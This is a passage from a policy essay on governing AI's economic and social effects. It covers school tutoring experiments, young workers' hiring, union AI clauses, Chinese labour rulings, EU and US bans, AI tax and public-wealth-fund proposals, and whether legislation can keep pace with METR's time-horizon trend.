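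The loss would be smaller if the safety work also made the models more useful, as research on following instructions has done. It would be larger if AI systems are speeding up their own development, because a small delay would then also delay the tools for the next round of research. A laboratory with a lead of several months could be 5% slower for a few years and still be ahead. A laboratory level with its rivals would probably redirect research only if its rivals had to do the same.

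## Which rules on AI use exist, and do they change outcomes?

Rules about how people use existing AI models could protect workers for longer than redirecting research could, but only if the same model can have different effects when used differently. The clearest evidence of such differences comes from maths lessons in Turkey.

### One model, two tutors

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, and the pupils practised on set problems and then sat an exam without books or computers.

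The researchers divided about fifty classes into three groups, which differed only in how they practised. One group had textbooks and notes. Another also had a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, with brief instructions to act as a tutor. The remaining classes used the same model with longer instructions that the school's teachers had helped to write. These instructions included the solution to every problem and a list of common mistakes, and required the model to give hints without giving the answer.

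| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutoring version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

On the exam, pupils who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only textbooks, with a margin of error from about 3% to 30%. Pupils with the tutoring version did about as well as the textbook group, so its longer instructions prevented the harm but didn't help pupils learn more than a textbook did.

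Pupils often just asked the plain chatbot for the answer, which it got right only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues checked whether pupils did worse on the exam where the chatbot had made more mistakes, and concluded that copying did more harm than the errors. This matters because GPT-4 is now very old, and a current model would make few mistakes in school maths, but pupils could copy from it just as easily. But the size of the effect may well have changed, and the experiment covered one subject at one school. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said they had tested only one tool with fairly simple instructions, so a better tutor might do more good (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

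Pupils with the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version overestimated how well they had done on the exam. This is a fair argument for letting schools choose which version pupils use.

Later studies mostly agree that the way students use AI matters, but their results are less clear. In a Stanford review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found 52 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect in a collection of 1,686. AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when it did their work for them, but neither use consistently improved learning. Most of the studies of students took place in universities, and none established whether gains last for months or years.

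One study in the review compared two kinds of practice problem on an American maths platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to paste. In supervised tests, they also did worse on the easily pasted kind relative to the kind with graphs.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without an ordinary chatbot. Those who had the chatbot scored higher on a later test taken without it, and part of the gain remained a week later. The gains lasted for students who had used it as a tutor and faded for those who had let it write for them. But the students chose how to use it, so this difference may arise because more motivated students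 chose to be tutored.

### Hiring of young workers

Evidence about work is less direct, because researchers mostly have to compare occupations rather than run experiments. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updates a 2025 study of payroll records, which now cover between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. It finds no widespread job losses from AI between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the others. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the others. Employers had hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

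Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model from those where they mostly use it to assist their own work. Employment growth among young workers was about 10% lower in occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common. For assisting uses, the difference was close to zero for young workers, while growth was about 2% higher for workers aged 41 to 49.

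In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet doubt that AI caused the fall. They work as economists at Google, which sells AI, but their argument is serious. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release and just as the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates. They also note that a hiring freeze automatically shrinks the youngest age group. If an occupation has equal numbers of people at every age and hires nobody for a year, a quarter of its 22-to-25-year-olds turn 26 and nobody replaces them. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

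Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates are a poor explanation for why the young did so much worse. In the August update, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed the result, and the gap kept widening after rates had fallen. But adjusting for education halved the gap between the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations, from 18% to 9%. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also only about 2% in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to tell apart from zero, compared with 13% in the payroll records.

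SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites studies that found less hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. A detailed Danish study found no effect of AI on earnings or hours. AI has probably reduced hiring of young Americans somewhat, but nobody can yet say by how much.

Even if AI caused the entire gap, a rule on how AI is used might not have closed it. People may hand work over to AI mainly in occupations where it can do the work. To test whether such a rule would help, researchers would need to compare, for example, call centres where the model drafts replies for clerks with similar call centres where it answers customers alone. The school experiment made that kind of comparison, but the payroll study didn't.

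### What unions have won

Few rules on AI have so far been shown to change outcomes, partly because most are new and partly because hardly anyone has collected data on whether people obey them and what effect they have.

Hollywood's writers won some of the earliest rules on how AI may be used in their work, after a strike of almost five months in 2023. Under the contract, as the Writers Guild of America summarised it for members (WGA 2023), AI cannot write or rewrite a script. A writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot require it and must tell the writer if any material it provides came from AI.

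The Writers Guild of America's rule on AI works mainly through pay and credit. A studio pays less for a rewrite than for an original screenplay, so without the rule it could save money by having AI produce a first draft and hiring a writer to fix it. WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that AI-generated text does not count as source material or reduce the writer's pay, though the studio can still generate the draft.

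The writers renewed the contract in April 2026 with 90% in favour, and it runs until May 2030. WGA reports that it keeps the 2023 protections and adds one about training. A studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the union, which can ask to discuss payment. The studios did not want to fix any payment this time, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*, so writers are not guaranteed any income from these licences.

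WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence* promises strong enforcement, but there seem to be no public figures on how often studios comply. A producer who privately asks a chatbot for plot ideas would be hard to catch. The number of working writers doesn't show the rules' effect either. The union says the industry's contraction has cut jobs, and the contract would not have stopped that, because its AI rules do not require studios to hire any particular number of writers.

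The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, faced two threats from AI. A digital replica copies a real actor, who has to consent and gets paid. A "synthetic" is an AI-generated character that looks like a real person but isn't based on an identifiable actor, so there is nobody to pay. Under the 2026 contract, studios agree not to give a synthetic a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) notes that the studio also has to show what the synthetic adds compared with a replica, which makes using one harder to justify.

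Studios have to give notice and bargain first. If they break the rules, the union can ask an arbitrator for more than an actor would have earned in the role. A penalty of only the unpaid wage would do little to deter studios, because they would lose nothing if caught and might not be caught. The contract also stops studios from using replicas in place of striking actors whose consent they would need, which makes it harder for studios to use AI to break the next strike.

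Members approved the contract in June with 91% in favor, on a turnout of 19%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The two sides did not define "significant additional value". The union expects the clause to confine synthetics to a few unusual cases, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, but that will depend on how arbitrators interpret the phrase. The contract runs until June 2030 and binds only the companies that sign it. Tilly Norwood, the AI-generated actress who caused an outcry in 2025, came from a small company in London.

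Dockworkers on the American Atlantic and Gulf coasts got a stricter rule. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. The resulting contract, which runs until September 2030, bans equipment that works without any human involvement, whether or not AI controls it. Employers may add partly automated cranes if they also add union jobs.

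Compliance is easier to check on a dock than in a writers' room, because a new crane is visible to everyone. The effect of the dock rules on employment is still unknown. The Pacific coast would be a useful comparison, because the union there has long let employers automate in return for money and job guarantees. But studies funded by the union and by employers disagree about whether automated terminals there have cut jobs.

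### Chinese rulings on dismissal

China has protected some workers from AI without passing a new law. An employer there may dismiss someone, with severance pay, if a major change in circumstances makes the employment contract impossible to carry out. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his company switched to AI and dismissed him. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because the company had chosen to adopt AI, so the switch did not count as a major change in circumstances.

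A court in Hangzhou reached a similar decision in 2026. A technology company had employed a man to check the output of AI models. When AI took over much of his work, the company offered him another post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. He refused, and it dismissed him. The court held that AI did not justify the dismissal and that the lower-paid post was not a reasonable offer.

These rulings make dismissal more expensive but don't prevent it. Severance is normally one month's pay for each year of service, and an employer who dismisses someone unlawfully owes double. For a worker with three years' service on 25,000 yuan a month, that means 150,000 yuan instead of 75,000. If AI does the job at almost no cost, the employer recovers the extra 75,000 in three months. Workers can ask for their jobs back instead, but a tribunal may decide that the job no longer exists.

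Chinese law also allows mass redundancies because of major technological innovation, provided the employer follows the procedure and has first tried changing employees' contracts. A company that replaces a whole department may therefore be in a stronger legal position than one that replaces a single checker.

The rulings apply only to workers who bring a case, and there are no good figures on how many employers have changed their plans in response. They also don't help people still looking for a job. If Chinese employers respond to AI by hiring fewer young people, as American ones seem to have done, a rule against dismissal won't address most of the effect and could make employers warier of hiring.

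### Bans on particular uses

The European Union's AI Act has the longest list of forbidden uses. Since February 2025 it has banned, among other things, AI that scores people on their social behaviour and then treats them unfairly, AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime from a personality profile alone, and AI that reads emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Parliament and the member states' governments passed the law. National authorities can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

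Some of these bans are hard to evaluate because few Europeans were doing what they forbid. The ban on emotion recognition at work is a better test. Companies sell software that judges call-centre workers' moods from their voices, which American employers may generally use but European ones may not. Researchers could compare the two, but there seems to be no published study of whether European use has fallen. It is too early to judge the Act's wider duties for risky but legal uses, such as software that sorts job applications, because the EU has postponed them until December 2027 or later.

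Some American states have gone further than the EU on therapy. In August 2025 Illinois banned therapy carried out by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for paperwork. Nevada passed a similar ban, while Utah allows mental health chatbots if they tell users they are not human.

At least some companies complied by blocking users in Illinois from their therapy apps. But people there can still describe the same problems to ChatGPT, because the law covers only services that offer therapy. The ban may therefore move people from a specialised product to one that wasn't designed for therapy, which could be a bad exchange. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, symptoms of depression fell more among people who used a purpose-built therapy chatbot than among people on a waiting list. However, researchers monitored the conversations in that trial, and commercial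 apps may be much worse. It is unknown whether the ban has left people in Illinois better or worse off.

The two largest American school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. A district can block chatbots on its own computers and watch pupils in class, but it can't supervise them at home. Copying is easiest on homework, so the bans are weakest where the Turkish results suggest they would help most. They also bar tutoring versions of chatbots.

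It is too early to know how the bans affect learning. New York's ban ends after middle school, so researchers could follow the same pupils into high school and see whether their results change compared with those of pupils in cities without a ban.

California's restriction on driverless cars took effect much faster. On 11 November 2026 the state barred Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, from freeways. Several of its cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, according to Waymo. The company could hardly evade the ban, because it needs the state's permission to operate and a driverless car on a freeway is easy to spot. The ban also led Waymo to pause freeway rides nationwide.

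California's freeway restriction could make travel safer or more dangerous. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) that, by the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If the same holds on freeways, passengers who now travel with a human driver are in more danger. But most of those miles were probably on ordinary streets, and an average over all driving is weak evidence about the fault that worried California, which could kill a road worker. Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, so the state restricted one use without ending the service.

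Rules on weapons have made the least progress, although a mistake there could kill the most people. On 21 November 2026, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that this took 13 years of discussion and that experts now have two years to write a text. Governments have not decided whether the text will be binding. The United States had proposed working towards a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

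No army has to change anything before the experts' text is due. The Pentagon wants a new drone command to begin operating by October 2027, about a year before that date, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026).

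## How could the gains from AI be shared?

Most rules on how people use AI don't determine who gets the money it makes. A technology's gains can reach people through wages, lower prices, income from shares and other property, or tax-funded public services and payments. AI that replaces labour would weaken wages most directly. It would raise income from property, but the richest tenth of US households own nearly 90% of household-held shares, and the poorer half own about 1%.

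Tax revenue would also fall, because governments rely heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, put labour's contribution to American federal revenue at about three-quarters. Suppose an economy earns $100, of which $60 goes to workers who pay 30% in tax and $40 to owners who pay 15%. The government collects $24. If AI raises total income to $110 but cuts the workers' share to 40%, the government collects only $23.10. Total income would have to reach about $114 for revenue to recover. Korinek and Stiglitz's finding that redistribution eventually works better than steering research therefore depends on governments raising more from sources other than wages.

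### Taxes on profits, capital and computing

A legislature can tax company profits without anyone else's consent, but the leading AI developers have little profit to tax. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI lose money and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits, partly from AI infrastructure, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

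One of these breaks lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it. A company that earns $100 billion and spends $100 billion on chips owes no federal income tax that year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would owe $16.8 billion that first year, at the federal rate of 21%. The break only postpones the tax, but a company that buys more chips every year can keep postponing it. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner want to deny the break to AI data centres. Analysts at the Tax Foundation, quoted by Thomson Reuters, would rather treat all investment alike and tax the profits that follow.

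Companies can also move profits abroad. An AI developer can sell the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, then pay the subsidiary to use it. More than 135 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15% minimum tax to discourage this, but in January 2026 they exempted US-based multinationals from its main cross-border rules.

A capital gains tax falls on shareholders instead, including investors in companies that don't make a profit yet. Shareholders can put off the tax by not selling, and if they die before selling, American law cancels the tax on their gains. Foreign shareholders generally owe no US tax on these gains.

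Taxes on computing are harder to define. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act puts a price on "computational processing" and measures it in units of 10 kilobytes of data (Leahey, 2026). Kilobytes measure the amount of data, not how much work a computer does with it. Congressman Greg Casar would tax AI companies on their tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) or their AI revenue, whichever is higher. Casar explains in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog that the revenue measure stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. The tax would start low and rise if AI caused heavy job losses. It would pay for housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

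A fixed charge per token would also rise relative to the price as AI got cheaper. A charge of 10 cents on tokens that sell for $10 is a 1% tax. If the price fell thirteenfold in a year, the same charge would be a 13% tax, and after another such year it would be a tax of about 170%.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI when a final customer buys it and exempt AI that businesses use to make other things. They compare taxing computing hardware to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, but exempting business inputs is standard advice in public finance, because taxes on them build up along the chain of production. A tax at the point of sale is also hard to avoid by moving computers, since the customers mostly stay where they are. A state that taxes data centres may lose the next one to another state or country.

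The exemption for businesses leaves a small tax base, though, so Korinek and Lockwood mainly advise shifting taxes from labour to consumption in general. They would also tax monopoly profits and other returns above those needed to make an investment worthwhile.

### A public share in AI companies

A public fund that owns shares avoids having to define a token. Suppose a fund owns 5% of a group of AI companies that make $1 trillion a year in profit and pay it all out. The fund would receive $50 billion a year, or about $147 for each of 340 million people. Paying everyone $10,000 a year would take $3.4 trillion, more than three times the companies' profit. With a 5% stake, the fund could pay that much only if the companies made $68 trillion a year, about twice the size of the American economy.

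A tax on all consumption could raise $3.4 trillion much sooner. American households spend roughly $21 trillion a year, so the tax would have to take about 16% of it. Someone who spends $30,000 a year would pay $4,800, receive $10,000 and come out $5,200 ahead, while someone who spends $200,000 would end up $22,000 worse off. This is a very large tax by American standards, but European countries already charge about 20% on most purchases.

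Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger stake. His bill would make every company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue give half of its stock to a fund, which would pay out 5% of its value each year (Axios, *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, 2026). Sanders expects the fund to hold $7 trillion, enough to pay each American about $1,030 a year. But share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so until the companies paid dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to raise the cash.

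The companies could not easily avoid a tax on stock they had already issued, but founders could set up the next AI company in another country. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive companies offshore. The bill would also require companies to separate their AI business from the rest, which would be hard for a company whose search engine uses AI to answer queries.

*Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman told Sanders he wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but could not support a 50% stake. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had raised the idea of giving the government 5% of OpenAI, with other American AI companies giving similar stakes. Teknisk Ukeblad's *FT*, a Norwegian summary of that report, gives OpenAI's value as $852 billion. Five percent of that would be a one-time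 sum of about $125 per American.

A public stake may also protect the companies. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. The suspicion about regulation is reasonable, because if every voter receives a dividend from OpenAI, a safety rule that delays its products also cuts everybody's payment.

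### Norway and Alaska

Norway taxes profits from oil and gas production at 78%, and the state also owns stakes in many fields. Since 1996 it has put the proceeds into a fund that was worth about $2.1 trillion at the end of 2025, or roughly $375,000 per Norwegian. More than half of that came from investment returns. The fund buys only foreign assets, so that oil money doesn't overheat the Norwegian economy. It may not hold more than 10% of the votes in a listed company, which keeps it from depending on any one company's success.

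Under a rule from 2001, the government should spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, which it now estimates at 3% a year. That is about $63 billion, or $11,000 per person, and it goes to hospitals, schools and other public services rather than to cheques for individuals. The government can spend more in a bad year, as it did during the Covid pandemic.

Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth. Since 1976, its constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its oil royalties in a fund, which now holds more than $80 billion. Nearly everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year, including children, gets the same amount. The dividend was $1,000 in 1982, a record $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 again in 2025, when that bought less than a third of what it had in 1982.

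The dividend originally followed a formula based on the fund's earnings. When low oil prices caused a state budget deficit in 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the payment. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators did not have to follow the formula, and they have argued over the amount ever since. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend.

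The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied whether the dividend made Alaskans work less. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before 1982. The share of Alaskans with a job did not fall, but the share in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think that some people worked less, but that the money Alaskans spent created jobs in local shops and services. Other economists have found that the dividend reduced the hours people worked.

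A payment of one or two thousand dollars is weak evidence about the effects of one that people could live on. In a more relevant experiment, which Altman helped fund, researchers gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Compared with people who got $50 a month, they worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week and were two percentage points less likely to have a job. These effects are modest and would matter less in an economy where AI already did most of the work.

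Both funds show that a government can turn income from a resource into lasting public wealth. Norway can tax oil profits at 78% because the oil stays under its seabed, and it refunds enough of the companies' costs that drilling is still profitable. An AI company, however, can move its model and its profits abroad. Norway also has only 5.6 million people. If its fund belonged to 340 million Americans, the same 3% would give each of them about $185 a year.

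### Promises to give away exceptional profits

A company can promise to share its profits without waiting for government. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that AI developers sign a binding contract to donate part of any profits that are enormous by historical standards. Signing costs a company little in advance, since such profits are unlikely, and may win it goodwill.

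In one example from that report, a company gives nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. With world output at about $120 trillion, a company that earned $1 trillion would owe about $9 billion, or roughly a dollar for every person on Earth. One that earned $3 trillion would owe about $370 billion, or $45 each. The clause therefore insures against one company coming to own much of the world economy, but it pays almost nothing in less extreme cases. A company could also reduce what it owed by spending its profits on more data centres, or by moving its best business to a firm that had not signed.

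In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised everything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it removed the cap in a restructuring and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company instead. At the end of that year the nonprofit held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, and it had given away about $41 million during the year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It has promised to spend $25 billion eventually. But OpenAI was able to renegotiate its original promise once the profits began to look possible, which is a warning about relying on pledges. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could demand conditions, but the people who might have received the money had no right to do so.

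### Laws, bills and company statements

Despite the many proposals, the law has changed little. A tax law of July 2025 made two of the most relevant American changes. It created investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for each child born between 2025 and 2028. If that $1,000 grows by 7% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $3,400 when the child turns 18. The law also made the immediate tax deduction for business equipment permanent. Chicago, which taxes cloud computing, raised its rate from 11% to 15% in January 2026.

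| Proposal | Who made it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund holding half of AI companies' stock | Sanders | Bill |
| Tax on tokens or AI revenue | Casar | Bill |
| Tax on "computational processing" | Kelly | Bill |
| No immediate deduction for AI data centres | Wyden, Warner | Proposals |
| 5% stakes for a public fund | Altman | Early talks, reported in July |
| Basic income if job losses are extreme and lasting | Amodei, Anthropic | Company statements |

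Trump said in June that if AI companies gave something back, "the public will become very rich" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*). His administration had already acquired 10% of the chipmaker Intel, so the government can obtain shares by making a deal. But there was no legal mechanism for passing shares in AI companies on to the public, according to Stan (2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

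The same month, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that fast growth could make wealth harder to share than to create. He wants governments to slow job losses first, with measures such as wage insurance, which would make up the difference in pay when people have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would add long-term support such as a universal basic income, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He gives no rates or amounts.

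Anthropic (2026) published a longer plan alongside the essay, with different measures for different levels of unemployment. At about 5%, the government would extend the children's accounts to adults and could put AI companies' shares in them. At about 10%, it would lengthen unemployment benefits, and Anthropic would also support rules to slow the replacement of workers, provided they bound every company. For unemployment above any historical peak, Anthropic lists basic income, public funds and taxes on AI use as candidates but is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

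OpenAI had published its own ideas in April. They include a public wealth fund, higher capital gains taxes on top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week at full pay, as The Decoder summarises. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes them as "intentionally early and exploratory". Statements like these are evidence that the companies accept the principle of sharing the gains, and voters can quote them later. But they don't bind anyone, and citizens may not keep enough power to insist on them.

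### Cheaper AI

Falling prices can share the gains from AI without a new law. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about thirteenfold a year. Some costs fell faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

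Competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, helps keep prices low. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. So a developer can only briefly charge a high price for a given ability.

If competition keeps AI companies' profits small, a public fund or windfall clause will pay little, because the gains will have gone to the people and businesses that use AI. A general tax on profits or consumption can still reach those gains. But cheap AI does little to reduce rent and the other expenses that take up most of a poor household's budget.

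Governments and companies can also make access free. Estonia began giving AI tools to about 20,000 secondary-school pupils in September 2025, and OpenAI offered Indians a free year of one of its paid plans that November. A company can end such an offer or add advertising to it, and a foreign government can cut off access, as the United States did when it applied export controls to two Anthropic models in the summer of 2026. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it, but those people need computers and electricity to run it.

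### Countries without AI companies

People in richer countries still use AI more, even though prices are low. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with 14% in poorer ones, and that the gap had widened slightly since the first half. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Israelis used Claude seven times as much as their share of the world's working-age population would predict, and Nigerians a fifth as much. More people everywhere probably use AI now. Free models seem to help, since Microsoft also estimated that Africans used the Chinese model DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. But about 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025.

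A country with no AI companies can tax the AI services its people buy. Many countries already charge value-added tax on foreign digital services. If Kenyans spent $500 million a year on AI, Kenya's 16% tax would raise $80 million, or about $1.40 per person. Taxing the foreign companies' revenue is riskier. Canada was about to collect such a tax from American technology companies in June 2025 when Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada dropped the tax within days.

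Countries without a frontier AI developer can also buy shares in AI companies. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, owns more than 1% of Nvidia and of Microsoft. This works only for countries with savings, and only once a company sells its shares to the public, as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to do in 2026. A few poorer countries have minerals or cheap electricity that AI companies need, and they can tax these much as Norway taxes oil.

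Most of the American plans offer foreigners nothing. The funds proposed by Sanders and Altman would pay Americans. Amodei wants democracies to share AI's benefits with developing countries, for instance by approving new drugs jointly, but he doesn't propose regular payments to them. The windfall clause, unusually, is meant to benefit all of humanity.

Sending the money would be the easier part. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52% of the world's people have any social protection, so many countries have no system for paying everyone. But in 2020, during the pandemic, Togo built a payment system in weeks and used it to pay roughly a quarter of its adults by mobile phone.

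## Does fast progress leave enough time to steer?

Togo could pay its citizens within weeks partly because it had just updated its voter register. Rules take longer when people oppose them. Britain's Factory Acts, for example, took decades. If a technology changes quickly, a rule may come too late or apply to something people no longer use.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what it will do to society. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In the early 1900s, for example, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. People had built their towns around cars before the deaths and congestion became obvious.

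Competition, long lead times and large scale all make a mature technology harder to change. Collingridge advised people to make decisions whose mistakes would show up quickly and be easy to undo, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he didn't think would solve the problem. A hospital that tries AI diagnosis in one department first can go back to relying on doctors much more easily than one that has stopped training them.

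*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it and build it into their lives. Laboratory tests can't replace that experience. The time available for steering therefore runs from when the effects become visible to when the technology becomes entrenched, and faster adoption can use up that time.

Suppose researchers can detect a technology's effect on jobs once 10% of firms use it. By the time 50% use it, going back is very expensive because firms have dismissed the people who knew how to do the work. Researchers need two years to establish the effect, and legislators then need four years to pass a law and bring it into force. If adoption takes ten years to rise from 10% to 50%, the law takes effect four years before adoption reaches 50%. If adoption takes only five years, while research and legislation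 still take six, the law takes effect a year too late.

Fast progress also makes evidence go out of date. The Turkish school experiment tested GPT-4, which few pupils would choose now. Economists are still arguing about AI's effect on young workers four years after ChatGPT came out.

### A hundredfold in two years

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR calls this length the model's time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, though the model may need much less time. On METR's newer and harder tasks, the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

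If the length of tasks that models can manage kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 6.7 times in two years, roughly a 100-fold increase. If legislators began work on a law when models could manage 27-hour tasks, and the law took two years, it would take effect when models could manage 2,700-hour tasks, which is more than a year of full-time work.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Even with a 10% error, the horizons would still grow by a factor of between about 65 and 170 in two years. The length of the horizons is much less certain, since a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

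But a hundredfold rise in the horizon need not change society a hundredfold. A clerk who answers complaints may spend ten minutes on each. Once a model can reliably handle ten-minute tasks, being able to handle month-long ones as well makes little difference to her job. Reliability matters too, because few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent very different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, equal multiples correspond more closely to equal increases in difficulty.

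Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check, which makes it easier for developers to train models on them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Given the hundredfold figure, a law may end up regulating AI systems very unlike those its drafters knew, but the figure is a poor estimate of how much people's lives will change in the meantime.

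### The EU's timetable

Two years would be quick for a large law. The European Union's AI Act will take more than seven years to go from proposal to full effect. The dates after the proposal come from the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its researchers last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the law | 0 |
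| July 2024 | EU publishes the final text | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on forbidden uses apply | 46 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 52 |
| August 2026 | Original date for high-risk uses, such as hiring software | 64 |
| December 2027 | New date for those uses | 80 |
| August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 88 |

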